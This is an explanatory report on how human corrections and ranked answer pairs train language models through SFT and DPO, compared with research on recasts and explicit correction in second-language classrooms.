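# Corrected outputs and ranked pairs as training signals for language models

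## Corrections and preference pairs as training signals

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then adjust it in post-training, where people's judgements of the model's own answers play a large part. A person can give such a judgement by correcting an answer, changing only what is needed to fix it, or by reading two answers and saying which is better.

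Suppose someone asks a model which Nobel Prize Marie Curie won first, and the model writes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903". She won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. One annotator changes "Chemistry" to "Physics" and nothing else. This correction is called an edit, or a post-edit among translators, and the original and corrected versions form an edit pair, in which the corrected version is treated as preferred. Another annotator creates a ranked pair by comparing the original with a separately generated answer, "Her first Nobel was the 1903 physics prize, which she shared with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel", and marking the new answer as better.

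Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, classify editing with the fewest possible changes as a special case of pairwise comparison. This is accurate as a description of the data format, since both methods produce two texts and a judgment of which is better. But Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a ranked pair usually consists of two independent samples from the model, whereas an edit pair consists of a model output and a person's revision of it.

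Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised in November 2026) divides current post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. A corrected output can serve as an example answer in supervised fine-tuning or as one half of a pair in preference fine-tuning, while a ranking is used in preference fine-tuning.

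### Fine-tuning on the corrected sentence

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats the corrected sentence as the text the model ought to have written and raises its probability token by token. With the input written out, the loss that Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) give in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

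Here $x$ is the input (the question about Curie), $y$ is the target text, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before that token. $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given the input and the target text so far. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token with probability near 0 adds a lot. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the sum. Lambert notes that this is the same loss used in pretraining, except that it leaves out the input tokens, so the model learns to produce answers and not questions.

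The formula for the SFT loss doesn't include "Chemistry", the word the annotator crossed out, and the training data doesn't record the deletion. Training lowers the probability of "Chemistry" only because probabilities sum to one. A model computes a raw score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to those scores is the model's prediction minus the target. Suppose every word is one token, and after "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in" the model gives 0.3 to "Physics", 0.6 to "Chemistry" and 0.1 to all other words combined. A training step then raises the score of "Physics" in proportion to 0.7, lowers the score of "Chemistry" in proportion to 0.6, and lowers the scores of the other words by a total proportional to 0.1.

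So "Chemistry" gets most of the reduction in this case because it was probable, not because it was the mistake. If the model had given "Chemistry" a probability of 0.05 and sampled it anyway, the push against it would be 0.05. If the model had written "Literature" instead, with the same probabilities, the update would be identical.

The training signal is concentrated on the corrected word, even though nobody marked it, because the model gave it a relatively low probability. The model wrote the other nine words itself and usually gives them high probability already. A word with probability 0.95 gets an upward push of 0.05, compared with 0.7 for "Physics".

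Without a penalty on rejected answers, training can make them more probable. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model, on only the preferred answers from a set of ranked dialogues and tracked the probability of the rejected ones. Both probabilities rose, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the preferred ones. They attribute this to the loss having no direct penalty for tokens outside the target, so a model that moves toward the general style of the good answers also moves toward the bad ones. The rejected answers in that experiment were separate texts, whereas an edit may share nine of its ten words with the original. A training step that makes those nine words more probable also makes most of the wrong sentence more probable.

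### From a verdict to a loss

A bare verdict needs some model of how verdicts come about before it can yield a loss. The usual choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers one item to another equal to the first item's share of their combined strength. Lambert rewrites the strengths as exponentials of unbounded scores, and dividing through gives

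$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer (w for win), $y_l$ is the dispreferred one (l for lose), the sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r(x,y)$ is the score or reward of answer $y$ to input $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, which means that a comparison leaves it open whether either answer is any good. People can rank two false sentences, and do.

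The older way to use such data was to fit a separate network to the rankings, so that it predicted $r$, and then to train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate network. They begin from the same goal as the older method: high reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model for that goal has a known form,

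$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

in which $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(g(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big)$, where the log-ratio $g(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how much likelier the answer is under this model than under the reference. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless, but it depends only on the input, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input. It drops out. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

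$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $D$ of inputs with their preferred and dispreferred answers, and $g_\theta$ is the log-ratio $g$ computed for $\pi_\theta$, the model in training. The quantity inside $\sigma$, called the margin, measures how much more the preferred answer has gained in log-probability, relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, than the dispreferred one. Training usually starts with $\pi_\theta$ as a copy of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the margin starts at 0. The gradient updates raise the probability of $y_w$ and lower that of $y_l$, and they are larger for pairs that the model still orders wrongly than for pairs it already separates well.

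Preference training re-ranks texts within the model's distribution, as Berger and colleagues put it, so a wide margin does not make the preferred answer likely. Two improbable texts can change places and both stay improbable. The preferred text can even lose probability as the margin grows, an effect called likelihood displacement. SFT pushes one text toward the top of the distribution without targeting any other text in particular.

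### What the loss does with each pair

Since the model writes token by token, the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and so is the margin. For the edit pair, the sum has twenty terms, ten for each version of the sentence. The first seven words, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in", are the same in both versions and follow the same text, so their terms have equal values and opposite signs, and cancel. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, every term before the first differing token vanishes from the gradient. The paper also notes a drawback, which is that if the model gives a word in the shared opening a low probability, DPO does not train the model to raise it, whereas SFT would.

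SFT pushes each word's score by an amount that depends on its current probability. In the DPO gradient at the eighth word, those amounts appear twice with opposite signs and cancel. This leaves a push of +1 on "Physics", −1 on "Chemistry" and 0 on every other word, all multiplied by one common factor for the pair. This pattern is the same whether "Chemistry" had a probability of 0.6 or 0.05. It describes only the raw scores at a single position. In a real network, all scores depend on the same parameters, so an update at one position also affects the scores at others.

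Both versions end with "in 1903", but the phrase follows "Physics" in one and "Chemistry" in the other, so the model computes its probabilities from different preceding text and the terms need not cancel. Training raises the probability of "in 1903" after "Physics" and lowers it after "Chemistry". This happens to be historically correct for the year, since 1903 was not the year of the chemistry prize, but it is noise for the word "in". Fodeh and colleagues call the general problem gradient dilution. They found it in structured records, where a wrong label near the top can precede a long stretch of identical punctuation and field names, and they measured that a substantial part of DPO's update goes to such material.

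No terms cancel in the ranked pair because the two answers differ from the first word, "Marie" against "Her". The margin has twenty-seven terms, seventeen for the preferred answer and ten for the other. Only two concern the field of the prize, and the rest concern the opening, the word order, "Nobel" in place of "Nobel Prize", the greater length and the mention of the co-winners. Training raises the probability of every token in the preferred answer and lowers the probability of every token in the other, including the correct "1903". Working out which parts of an output earned the praise or blame is called credit assignment, and a single ranked pair gives no way to do it. The annotator may not have noticed the mistake and may just have liked the extra detail.

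Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, object that DPO sums the token terms with equal weight, although one false token can reverse a preference and filler words hardly affect it. They instead weight each token by the size of its log-ratio and by the reference model's confidence at that point, and recompute the weights during training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with pairs ranked by a reward model, this raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 40.8% under plain DPO to 50.6%. But the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. So equal weighting does waste some of the training signal, but reweighting tokens by signals from inside the model is not a general substitute for knowing where the mistake was.

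A model might still learn which parts of an answer are at fault from rankings of whole answers, because a dataset contains thousands of pairs. Accidental differences between answers favor the better answer in some pairs and the worse one in others, while falsehood, if annotators consistently dislike it, always counts against an answer. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence that this happens in *From r to Q*. They trained a model with DPO on ranked summaries of Reddit posts, took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, and planted two errors in it: a salary of 250k instead of 38k, and a "management position" instead of an entry-level one. The trained model's log-ratios singled out the tokens of both errors and stayed much the same elsewhere. The researchers describe the result as qualitative, and we can't tell from a few examples with glaring errors how often the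 method would find a subtle one. But the examples do show that a model trained on many ranked pairs can locate an error even when a single pair doesn't identify it. One edit pair still locates an error more clearly than one ranked pair, but how much of that advantage remains at scale is an empirical question.

### Counting what the annotator conveys

The difference can be measured in bits. A choice among $N$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 N$ bits of information. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats whatever a person does to instruct a machine as a choice from a set of options, so kinds of feedback can be compared by how much each should reveal about what the person wants. A forced choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit.

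Suppose an annotator corrects one token in a 50-token text, using a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Choosing the position gives up to 5.6 bits of information and choosing the replacement gives up to 15.6, for a total of up to about 21 bits. An annotator who could only choose between two options at a time would need at least 22 choices to specify the same edit.

Both figures are upper limits, and feedback from real annotators carries much less information. A reader who knows Curie's life expects one of two corrections to the sentence, "Physics" for "Chemistry" or "1911" for "1903". If these are equally likely, the edit gives that reader 1 bit, no more than a ranking could. ("Physics" is right because the question was about her first prize.) A ranking also carries less than its maximum when the outcome is predictable. If one could guess the outcome correctly nine times in ten, the ranking carries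 about half a bit.

The bit count is an upper bound on the information the annotator adds to the record, and it doesn't measure how much of that information a training method recovers. SFT discards the original text, and with it the explicit indication of where the error was. DPO on an edit pair keeps both texts but reduces them to a single margin, part of which goes to the tail. Some bits may also be unrelated to the error. If the annotator also changes "won" to "received" as a matter of taste, that change counts as much as the factual correction. A ranking adds only one bit, but it comes with two complete texts, and training on many such pairs can extract regularities that no single annotator pointed out.

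Experiments outside language models suggest the same caution. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) constructs a small environment where either comparisons or demonstrations can be more informative, depending on the environment's parameters. In a demonstration, a person can choose any course of action. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, demonstrations yield a lot of information at first and then level off, while comparisons go on to yield more, but slowly. An edit resembles a demonstration because the person has many options, though they start from the model's text rather than from scratch.

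Corrections carry more information than comparisons, but they are also harder to give. Jiang and colleagues describe comparisons as easy to collect and low in information. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the trade-off between richness and efficiency as fundamental, and adds that corrections take relatively high effort and depend on the evaluator's skill. An annotator who does not know what Curie won in 1903 can still choose between the two answers, and may choose correctly, but cannot write the correction.

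### A comparison with the language classroom

Language teachers have long faced a similar choice, and researchers on second-language learning have names for the options. Suppose a learner of English says "She win the prize in 1903". The teacher may respond with a recast, such as "Yes, she won it in 1903", which reformulates the sentence without the error and without saying that there was one. In an explicit correction, the teacher supplies the right form and says that the learner's form was wrong: "Not *win*. You should say *won*." The teacher may also withhold the right form and get the learner to find it, for instance by asking "She what?" Researchers call this a prompt, but this report calls it a teacher prompt because "prompt" also means the input to a language model.

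Uptake is whatever the learner says or does in the next turn in response to the feedback, and repair is uptake that fixes the error. A learner who answers a recast with "yes" shows uptake without repair. Researchers distinguish positive evidence, information about what is correct in the language, from negative evidence, information about what is incorrect. A recast supplies positive evidence, but it supplies negative evidence only if the learner notices that the teacher changed something. Explicit correction supplies both, and a teacher prompt supplies only negative evidence.

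These terms suggest an analogy. SFT on edits resembles a recast, because it supplies the right form without marking the old one as wrong. DPO on an edit pair resembles explicit correction, because it supplies both forms and labels which is right. If the resemblance extends beyond the format, findings about when explicit correction helps learners more than recasts do should also apply to the choice between SFT and edit pairs. Researchers have only begun to test this hypothesis on language models, and there are reasons to doubt it. A learner who hears a recast has just spoken the faulty sentence and can compare the two, but the SFT loss does not contain the faulty sentence, so SFT conveys less than a recast in that respect. Both kinds of training also leave no room for uptake when they run on a fixed dataset, because the model makes no second attempt for anyone to judge.

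The ranked pair has no exact counterpart in the classroom. A teacher would have to listen to two differently worded attempts at the same thought and say only "the second was better". This is a kind of negative evidence, but the learner would know only that the first attempt was worse, not where it went wrong or whether the second was correct. The closest equivalent is a teacher prompt, which also withholds the correct form, but with a prompt the teacher points to a particular error and asks the learner to try again.

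## Recasts and learner uptake in French immersion classrooms

French immersion schools in Quebec teach science, mathematics and other subjects in French to children who mostly speak another language at home. Teachers often correct students' French in passing during these lessons. Lyster and Ranta (1997), in *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake*, counted teachers' responses to errors and what students did next. They analysed 27 lessons (18.3 hours) from four Montreal-area classes, three in grade 4 and one that combined grades 4 and 5. They left out formal grammar lessons, and the teachers did not know that the study was about correction.

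The students took 3,268 turns. About a third of these contained an error, an unsolicited switch to the student's first language, or a failed attempt to fix an earlier error. The teachers gave feedback on 62% of the faulty turns, 686 times in all. Students responded to 55% of the feedback and fixed the error after 27% of it.

Lyster and Ranta sorted the feedback into six kinds: recasts, explicit corrections, and four kinds of teacher prompt. In an elicitation, the teacher asks for the correct form ("How do we say that in French?") or starts a sentence and pauses for the student to finish it. Metalinguistic feedback is a comment or question about the language itself, such as "Is it masculine?" In a clarification request, the teacher says something like "Pardon?" In a repetition, the teacher repeats the student's wrong words, usually with a change of intonation.

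Uptake could be as little as a hesitation or the same error again. After a recast or an explicit correction, a student could repair the error only by repeating the teacher's words or using them in a longer sentence. After a teacher prompt, the student or a classmate had to find the right form.

In one lesson a student said "L'eau érable" for maple sap. The teacher said "L'eau d'érable. C'est bien" ("Maple sap. Good") and moved on, so this was a recast without uptake. Another student, talking about some visitors, used the wrong auxiliary verb for "they came" and said "ils ont venu chez moi". The teacher interjected "Sont venus", and the student continued "Sont venus chez moi pour jouer", which counts as repair. A third student used the masculine "celui" to ask whether the groundhog was the one on top. The teacher said only "Pardon?", and the student asked again with the feminine "celle".

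Recasts were the teachers' favourite by a wide margin, and students were the least likely to respond to them. These are the figures from Lyster and Ranta:

| Feedback | Times used | Share of all feedback | Followed by uptake | Followed by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | 375 | 55% | 31% | 18% |
| Elicitation | 94 | 14% | 100% | 46% |
| Clarification request | 73 | 11% | 88% | 27% |
| Metalinguistic feedback | 58 | 8% | 86% | 45% |
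| Explicit correction | 50 | 7% | 50% | 36% |
| Repetition of the error | 36 | 5% | 78% | 31% |

Because teachers used them so often, recasts still led to 66 of the 184 repairs, more than any other kind of feedback. But in all 66, the student repeated what the teacher had just said. Lyster and Ranta suggested that teachers rely less on recasts and use the alternatives more. They favoured teacher prompts in particular, arguing that students who retrieve a form themselves may revise their ideas about the language.

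The counts support the complaint about recasts better than they support withholding the answer. Together, the four teacher prompts led to repair 38% of the time, hardly more than explicit correction. When students did respond to a recast, they repaired the error in 57% of cases, compared with 42% for teacher prompts, presumably because copying a form is easier than finding one. Recasts stand out because more than two thirds of them got no response.

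### Why a recast can pass unnoticed

The student who heard "L'eau d'érable. C'est bien" had some reason to think the answer was right, because teachers in these classes also repeated correct answers in much the same way. When a student said that a hen's young are "des poussins" (chicks), the same teacher replied "Des poussins, c'est bien". Lyster (1998), in *Recasts, Repetition, and Ambiguity in L2 Classroom Discourse*, classified the 377 recasts in the recordings by their function in the conversation and compared them with the teachers' repetitions of correct answers. Recasts and repetitions served the same functions in the same proportions, and teachers added words of approval to both equally often. According to Lyster (1997), in *The classroom and immersion pedagogy*, repetitions were also more common, following 19% of student turns, compared with 11% for recasts.

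A student who notices the change may still misread it. In *Form in immersion classroom discourse*, Lyster describes a science lesson about a drop of water that wants to warm up. A student explained "Parce qu'elle est trop froid", using the verb "to be" where French uses "to have", and the teacher answered "Parce qu'elle a trop froid, O.K." The student could take this for another way of saying the same thing, just as "on est allé" and "nous sommes allés" both mean "we went". The recast gives positive evidence for "elle a" without ruling out "elle est".

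But the students responded differently to the two kinds of reply. Lyster found uptake after 31% of recasts but only 5% of repetitions of correct answers, and concluded that something the audio recordings had not clearly captured was reducing the ambiguity. So some children could sometimes tell that a recast was a correction.

Researchers can only guess from transcripts what a learner noticed. In *Learners' Interpretations of Recasts*, Carpenter, Jeon and colleagues (2006) asked learners directly, after showing 34 advanced adult learners of English video clips of a native speaker responding to another learner. Nine clips contained recasts, nine contained repetitions of correct sentences, and seven contained other remarks. For half of the viewers, the researchers erased what the other learner had said. Viewers who heard the original error recognised 33% of the recasts as corrections, compared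 with 20% for those who did not. Both groups most often interpreted recasts as plain repetitions.

Recognition also varied with the kind of error. Viewers who heard the error recognised 58% of pronunciation recasts, 43% of vocabulary recasts and 19% of grammar recasts. The grammar recasts were also the longest, averaging ten words against three for pronunciation, which may explain some of the difference. The viewers were judging other people's errors, which may be harder than noticing a correction of their own errors. But they saw each clip three times and had a worksheet that listed correction as a possible answer, help that a nine-year-old in a science lesson doesn't get.

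A learner who mistakes a recast for agreement may change nothing, but a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) update raises the probability of the corrected words even if nothing marks them as a correction.

### What uptake can and cannot measure

Learners repaired their errors after 36% of explicit corrections and 18% of recasts, but these figures are too weak to show that telling learners they were wrong doubles the effect of a correction. They are therefore also too weak to support the analogous argument for training language models on edit pairs rather than with SFT.

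For one thing, students often had no chance to reply. When feedback drew no uptake, the teacher had carried on with the lesson 75% of the time, and a student had changed the subject in the other 25%. Lyster and Ranta give this split only for all six kinds of feedback together, a total of 310 cases without uptake, of which 260 followed recasts. Even if every student who changed the subject did so after a recast, that would account for at most 78 recasts, compared with 115 that students responded to. So when a student spoke next, at least 60% of recasts led to uptake and at least 34% to repair, nearly double the figures in the table. Elicitation always led to uptake for the opposite reason. A teacher who asks a question or stops in mid-sentence gives the student the next turn, and even a hesitation then counts as uptake.

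The teachers' choice of feedback also varied with the type of error and the class. In *Negotiation of Form, Recasts, and Explicit Correction in Relation to Error Types*, Lyster found that the same four teachers tended to recast errors of grammar and pronunciation and to use teacher prompts for errors of vocabulary. Recasts worked well for pronunciation, while teacher prompts led to almost two thirds of the grammatical repairs. One teacher's students had been in immersion since grade 1 and knew more French than the others. Her class accounts for about half of all the teacher prompts in the table but only a quarter of the recasts, so some of the success of teacher prompts may be due to the students' stronger French.

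It is also unclear whether repair has much to do with learning. A student may repeat "sont venus" without having understood that "ont venu" was wrong, or may understand the correction and say nothing. Lyster and Mori (2006), in *Interactional Feedback and Instructional Counterbalance*, point out that once a teacher has both begun and finished a correction, the student has no conversational need to repeat it.

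Carpenter and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Mackey and Philp that linked recasts to learning regardless of how learners responded at the time, and they warn that uptake may be a "red herring" as a measure of outcomes. Lyster and Mori, by contrast, cite three studies in which learners who repeated a recast were more likely to have recognised it as a correction or to do well on the form later. Those results do not show that repeating helped, since learners who are ready for a form may be the ones who both repeat it and learn it. Lyster and Ranta called any claims about learning speculative, because they had coded only the turn right after the feedback. Finding out whether repeating a recast helps requires experiments that test learners afterwards.

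### Other classrooms

Panova and Lyster (2002), in *Patterns of Corrective Feedback and Uptake in an Adult ESL Classroom*, applied the same coding to ten hours of English lessons for 25 adults in Montreal, most of them near-beginners from Haiti. They expected adults to respond to recasts more than children do, because adults learn more deliberately. The teacher again used recasts for 55% of her feedback (226 of 412 instances). Uptake followed 40% of the recasts, somewhat more than among the children, but only 13% led to repair.

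One student supplied 53% of the repairs that followed recasts, so the rest of the class rarely repaired their errors after one. After a lesson, the same student asked the teacher why she did not correct his errors. Teacher prompts led to repair more often than recasts did, as they had with the children. Elicitation, for example, led to repair 11 times out of 15, though 15 cases are too few for a reliable rate.

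Adults in New York responded differently. In *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake in Adult ESL Classrooms*, Suzuki recorded three novice teachers whose students came from many countries. Recasts were again the most common feedback, but students repaired the error after about two thirds of them and failed to respond to only 6%. Suzuki suggests that these students wanted correction and had no shared first language to fall back on. Also, more than half of the recasts concerned pronunciation errors, for which recasts had worked well in Montreal. The sample is small, at about 130 pieces of feedback, but it is enough to show that recasts don't always get a low response and that age alone doesn't explain why they sometimes do.

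Lyster and Mori re-analysed the French recordings, with slightly different totals, and compared them with 14.8 hours of recordings from three Japanese immersion classes at an elementary school in the United States. Teachers in both settings used recasts more than any other type of feedback. Repair followed 19% of recasts in the French classes and 50% in the Japanese classes. Recasts accounted for 38% of all repairs in the French classes and 68% in the Japanese classes.

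Recasts were not the only effective feedback in the Japanese classes, though. Explicit correction also led to repair 50% of the time, and recasts produced most of the repairs partly because teachers used them so often. Teacher prompts led to repair at similar rates in both settings, 38% in French and 42% in Japanese. The success of feedback that supplies the right form, especially recasts, depended more on the classroom.

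Lyster and Mori looked for the reason in how the classes spent their time. The Japanese classes spent 17% of their time repeating things in chorus, which the French classes never did, and they did far more reading aloud and other speaking practice. Students who were used to repeating the teacher's model sentences would naturally repeat a recast too. Lyster and Mori also mention that Japanese is much further from English than French is, and that the American children hardly heard Japanese outside school. Both factors may have made the children pay more attention to form.

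From this they propose the counterbalance hypothesis, which holds that feedback changes a learner's language more when it goes against the classroom's usual emphasis. Teacher prompts should help in lessons that centre on meaning, because they turn attention to form. Recasts should help where students already practise form a great deal, because the conversation stays on its subject and the students notice the correction anyway. The Japanese figures fit this hypothesis, but they could also reflect a habit of repeating the teacher, since children with that habit will repair more errors after recasts whether or not they notice that anything was wrong.

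## Experiments comparing kinds of correction for language learners

Classroom counts record what learners do in the turn after a correction. To find out what they learn, researchers give groups different kinds of feedback on the same point of grammar and then test them. Most of these experiments have a posttest soon after the feedback, and many add a delayed posttest weeks later. A control group usually takes the same tests without feedback.

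### A bare verdict and the right answer

Carroll and Swain (1993), in *Explicit and Implicit Negative Feedback*, distinguished telling learners whether an answer was right from giving them the right answer. They taught 100 Spanish-speaking adults the English dative alternation, which turns "She gave a book to Ann" into "She gave Ann a book". Not every verb allows the change; "She explained the problem to Ann" can't become "She explained Ann the problem". The researchers presented the alternation as a simple rearrangement of words and tested whether feedback helped learners discover which verbs don't allow it.

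The response to a learner's mistake depended on the group. The first group got an explanation of the restriction, the second was told only that the answer was wrong, the third heard the correct sentence, and the fourth was asked whether they were sure. The fifth group got no feedback. After each of the two feedback sessions, the learners produced sentences without help.

Ellis, Loewen and Erlam (2006), in *Implicit and Explicit Corrective Feedback and the Acquisition of L2 Grammar*, reviewed this experiment and ten others. They report that all four feedback groups did better than the fifth group on both rounds of sentences, and that the group that got the explanation did best. They report no advantage for learners who heard the right sentence over those who heard only that theirs was wrong.

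That is a good result for bare verdicts, but the grammar point favoured them because the alternation offers only two word orders. A learner who hears that one is wrong can infer the other, while most errors leave more possibilities open. The learners who heard the right sentence also had help that children in immersion classes don't get. Sato notes in *Constitution of form-orientation* that they knew in advance that a recast would follow an error, so they didn't have to guess whether the reply was a correction. In effect, both groups learned that they had been wrong, and the recast group also heard the right form.

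Carroll used the same five conditions in a study published in 2001, this time with 100 adults who were learning to form English nouns from verbs. Every kind of feedback helped them with the words it corrected. Only the groups that got the explanation or heard "are you sure?" could then extend the pattern to other words. That question conveys less than the statement that an answer is wrong, so it is hard to see why it should teach more, and the difference between the groups that got these two responses may be due to chance. It is more interesting that learners who were given the correct form did not extend the pattern to new words, because other experiments found the same thing.

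Leeman (2003) got nearly the opposite result on bare verdicts, finding that pointing out a problem without correcting it had no measurable effect. Her 74 participants were first-year university students of Spanish learning noun-adjective agreement. One group heard recasts. A second was alerted to problems but never heard the right form. A third got no feedback on errors but heard correct forms with extra emphasis, and a fourth served as the control. The students then described pictures soon after the treatment and again later. Only the recast and emphasis groups did better than the control group on any measure, and they did not differ from each other. So the recasts seem to have worked by making the right form prominent.

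The two findings may differ because being told only that an answer is wrong helps only learners who have another answer to try. Carroll and Swain had taught their learners the alternation just beforehand, while a first-year student may not know Spanish agreement well enough to replace a wrong ending with the right one. In *The Case for Variety in Corrective Feedback Research*, Lyster and Ranta (2013) argue similarly that teacher prompts do little good when they ask for something the learner has not yet acquired.

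Two computer-based experiments fit this explanation, because the programs gave learners a limited task with limited answers. Sanz (2003) taught 28 first-year students where to put Spanish object pronouns. Those who saw only a message such as "Sorry, try again" improved as much as those who got grammatical explanations. Rosa and Leow (2004) tested 100 advanced students on Spanish conditional sentences and found that a plain right-or-wrong message worked better than no feedback. An explanation with a second try worked even better on some tests, but not all.

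### A hint about the rule or the right form

Ellis and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with three classes at a private language school in New Zealand. The 34 students had an average age of 25, and most were from East Asia. The experiment targeted the regular past tense ending "-ed". The students already knew the rule. On a written pretest they judged about three quarters of the relevant sentences correctly, but in speech they got the ending right only about 30% of the time.

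Two of the classes spent an hour, spread over two days, retelling stories from pictures, and the same researcher taught both. In the recast class, when a student said "follow" where the story needed the past tense, the researcher replied "Followed". In the other class, when a student said "He kiss her", the researcher repeated the wrong word and added "you need past tense". That reply is a teacher prompt, in the terms used here, because it points out the error and names the rule but leaves the student to produce "kissed". The third class had its normal lessons and got no feedback on "-ed".

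In the main test, students heard statements such as "An American invent Microsoft Word", indicated whether they agreed, and then repeated the statement in correct English. The researchers wanted students to focus on meaning and speak before they had time to apply rules, so that the test would measure intuitive knowledge. Only some of the verbs had come up in the lessons. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before the lessons, one day after them, and 12 days after that.

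| Class | All verbs | Verbs from the lessons | New verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recasts | 24 → 36 → 44 | 25 → 47 → 58 | 23 → 29 → 35 |
| Hint about the rule | 39 → 50 → 69 | 48 → 66 → 78 | 32 → 37 → 63 |
| No feedback | 25 → 32 → 33 | 21 → 38 → 42 | 27 → 27 → 27 |

On the first posttest, the classes did not differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for pretest scores. On the delayed test, the class that got hints outscored both other classes on new verbs. On verbs from the lessons, it significantly outscored only the class without feedback.

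The recast class gained slightly more than the hint class on verbs from the lessons, 33 percentage points compared with 30. On new verbs, the recast class gained only 12 points, while the hint class gained 31. As Carroll found, learners who heard the right form learned it for the verbs they had practised, while learners who heard about the rule also applied it to new verbs. The hint class also received fewer corrections, 40 compared with 52.

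The design leaves room for other explanations. The researchers had to use whole classes, and the hint class was 15 points ahead of the recast class before the experiment began. Students at the school had three to five hours of English a day, so almost two weeks of other lessons came between the two posttests. Ellis and colleagues think the advantage appeared late because conscious knowledge takes time to influence intuitive use. They may be right, but a difference between the classes' other lessons would also have shown up late. The third class never did the storytelling tasks, so comparing it with the other two can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

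The hint class also scored significantly higher than the recast class after 12 days on a written test of whether sentences were grammatical. This result adds little evidence, because the class without feedback improved by 12 points on that test, more than either of the other two.

Ellis and colleagues describe the result as an advantage of explicit over implicit feedback. None of the classes received explicit correction, however, so the result isn't evidence for it. The students who did best had to find the right form themselves, with the help of a rule they already knew. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say whether either kind of feedback would have worked for grammar that was new to the students.

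### The same corrections, marked and unmarked

Feedback on writing is closer to editing a text. In *Learners' Uses of Two Types of Written Feedback* (Sachs and Polio, 2007), adult learners of English wrote a composition, compared it with a corrected version, and then revised it. The corrected version was either an error correction, which showed the original text with the wrong words crossed out and the right ones written in, or a reformulation, which was a clean new version without any marks. One learner had written "his tammy was shaked". The reformulation read "his tummy was shaking". In the error correction, "tammy" and "shaked" were crossed out and replaced with "tummy" and "shaking".

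The two formats thus contained the same corrections. Learners who got a reformulation could find every change by comparing the two texts word by word, which those who got an error correction didn't need to do.

In the first experiment, 15 learners worked under three conditions: error correction, reformulation, and reformulation while thinking aloud. Their revisions were significantly more accurate after error correction than after reformulation. Their think-aloud comments suggested that noticing a change was associated with revising it accurately. But thinking aloud made the revisions less accurate, so the method interfered with what the researchers wanted to observe.

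Some learners had reported memorising the corrections. Marked changes are easier to memorise than unmarked ones, so memorising alone could have caused the difference. Sachs and Polio therefore ran a second experiment with 54 learners. They assigned each person to only one condition, added a control group, and changed the procedure to discourage memorising. Error correction again led to significantly more accurate revisions than reformulation.

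This is the cleanest evidence in the field that marking an error helps when the right form is available either way. The contrast resembles the one between supervised fine-tuning and edit pairs, but the finding may not apply to models. Its scope is narrow even for people, because the learners revised the composition on which they had just received feedback. The experiments measured how well they could use the corrections, not whether they would write "shaking" in a new composition a month later.

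Learners don't necessarily prefer the format that Sachs and Polio found more effective. The 14 adults in *Feedback on EFL Learners' Writing* went through the same three stages and responded more positively to reformulations than to written corrections. The sample was small, so this is more a reason for caution than a contrary result.

### What the pooled results add

Most of these experiments are small, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. To put different tests on one scale, a meta-analysis converts each result into an effect size. This is usually the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

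In the experiment on "-ed", the size of the hint class's advantage over the recast class depends on whether final scores or gains are compared. On the delayed speaking test, the hint class was about 1.2 standard deviations ahead, which would be a very large effect, but it had already been about 0.9 ahead on the pretest. Its gain was larger by 10 percentage points, or roughly half a standard deviation.

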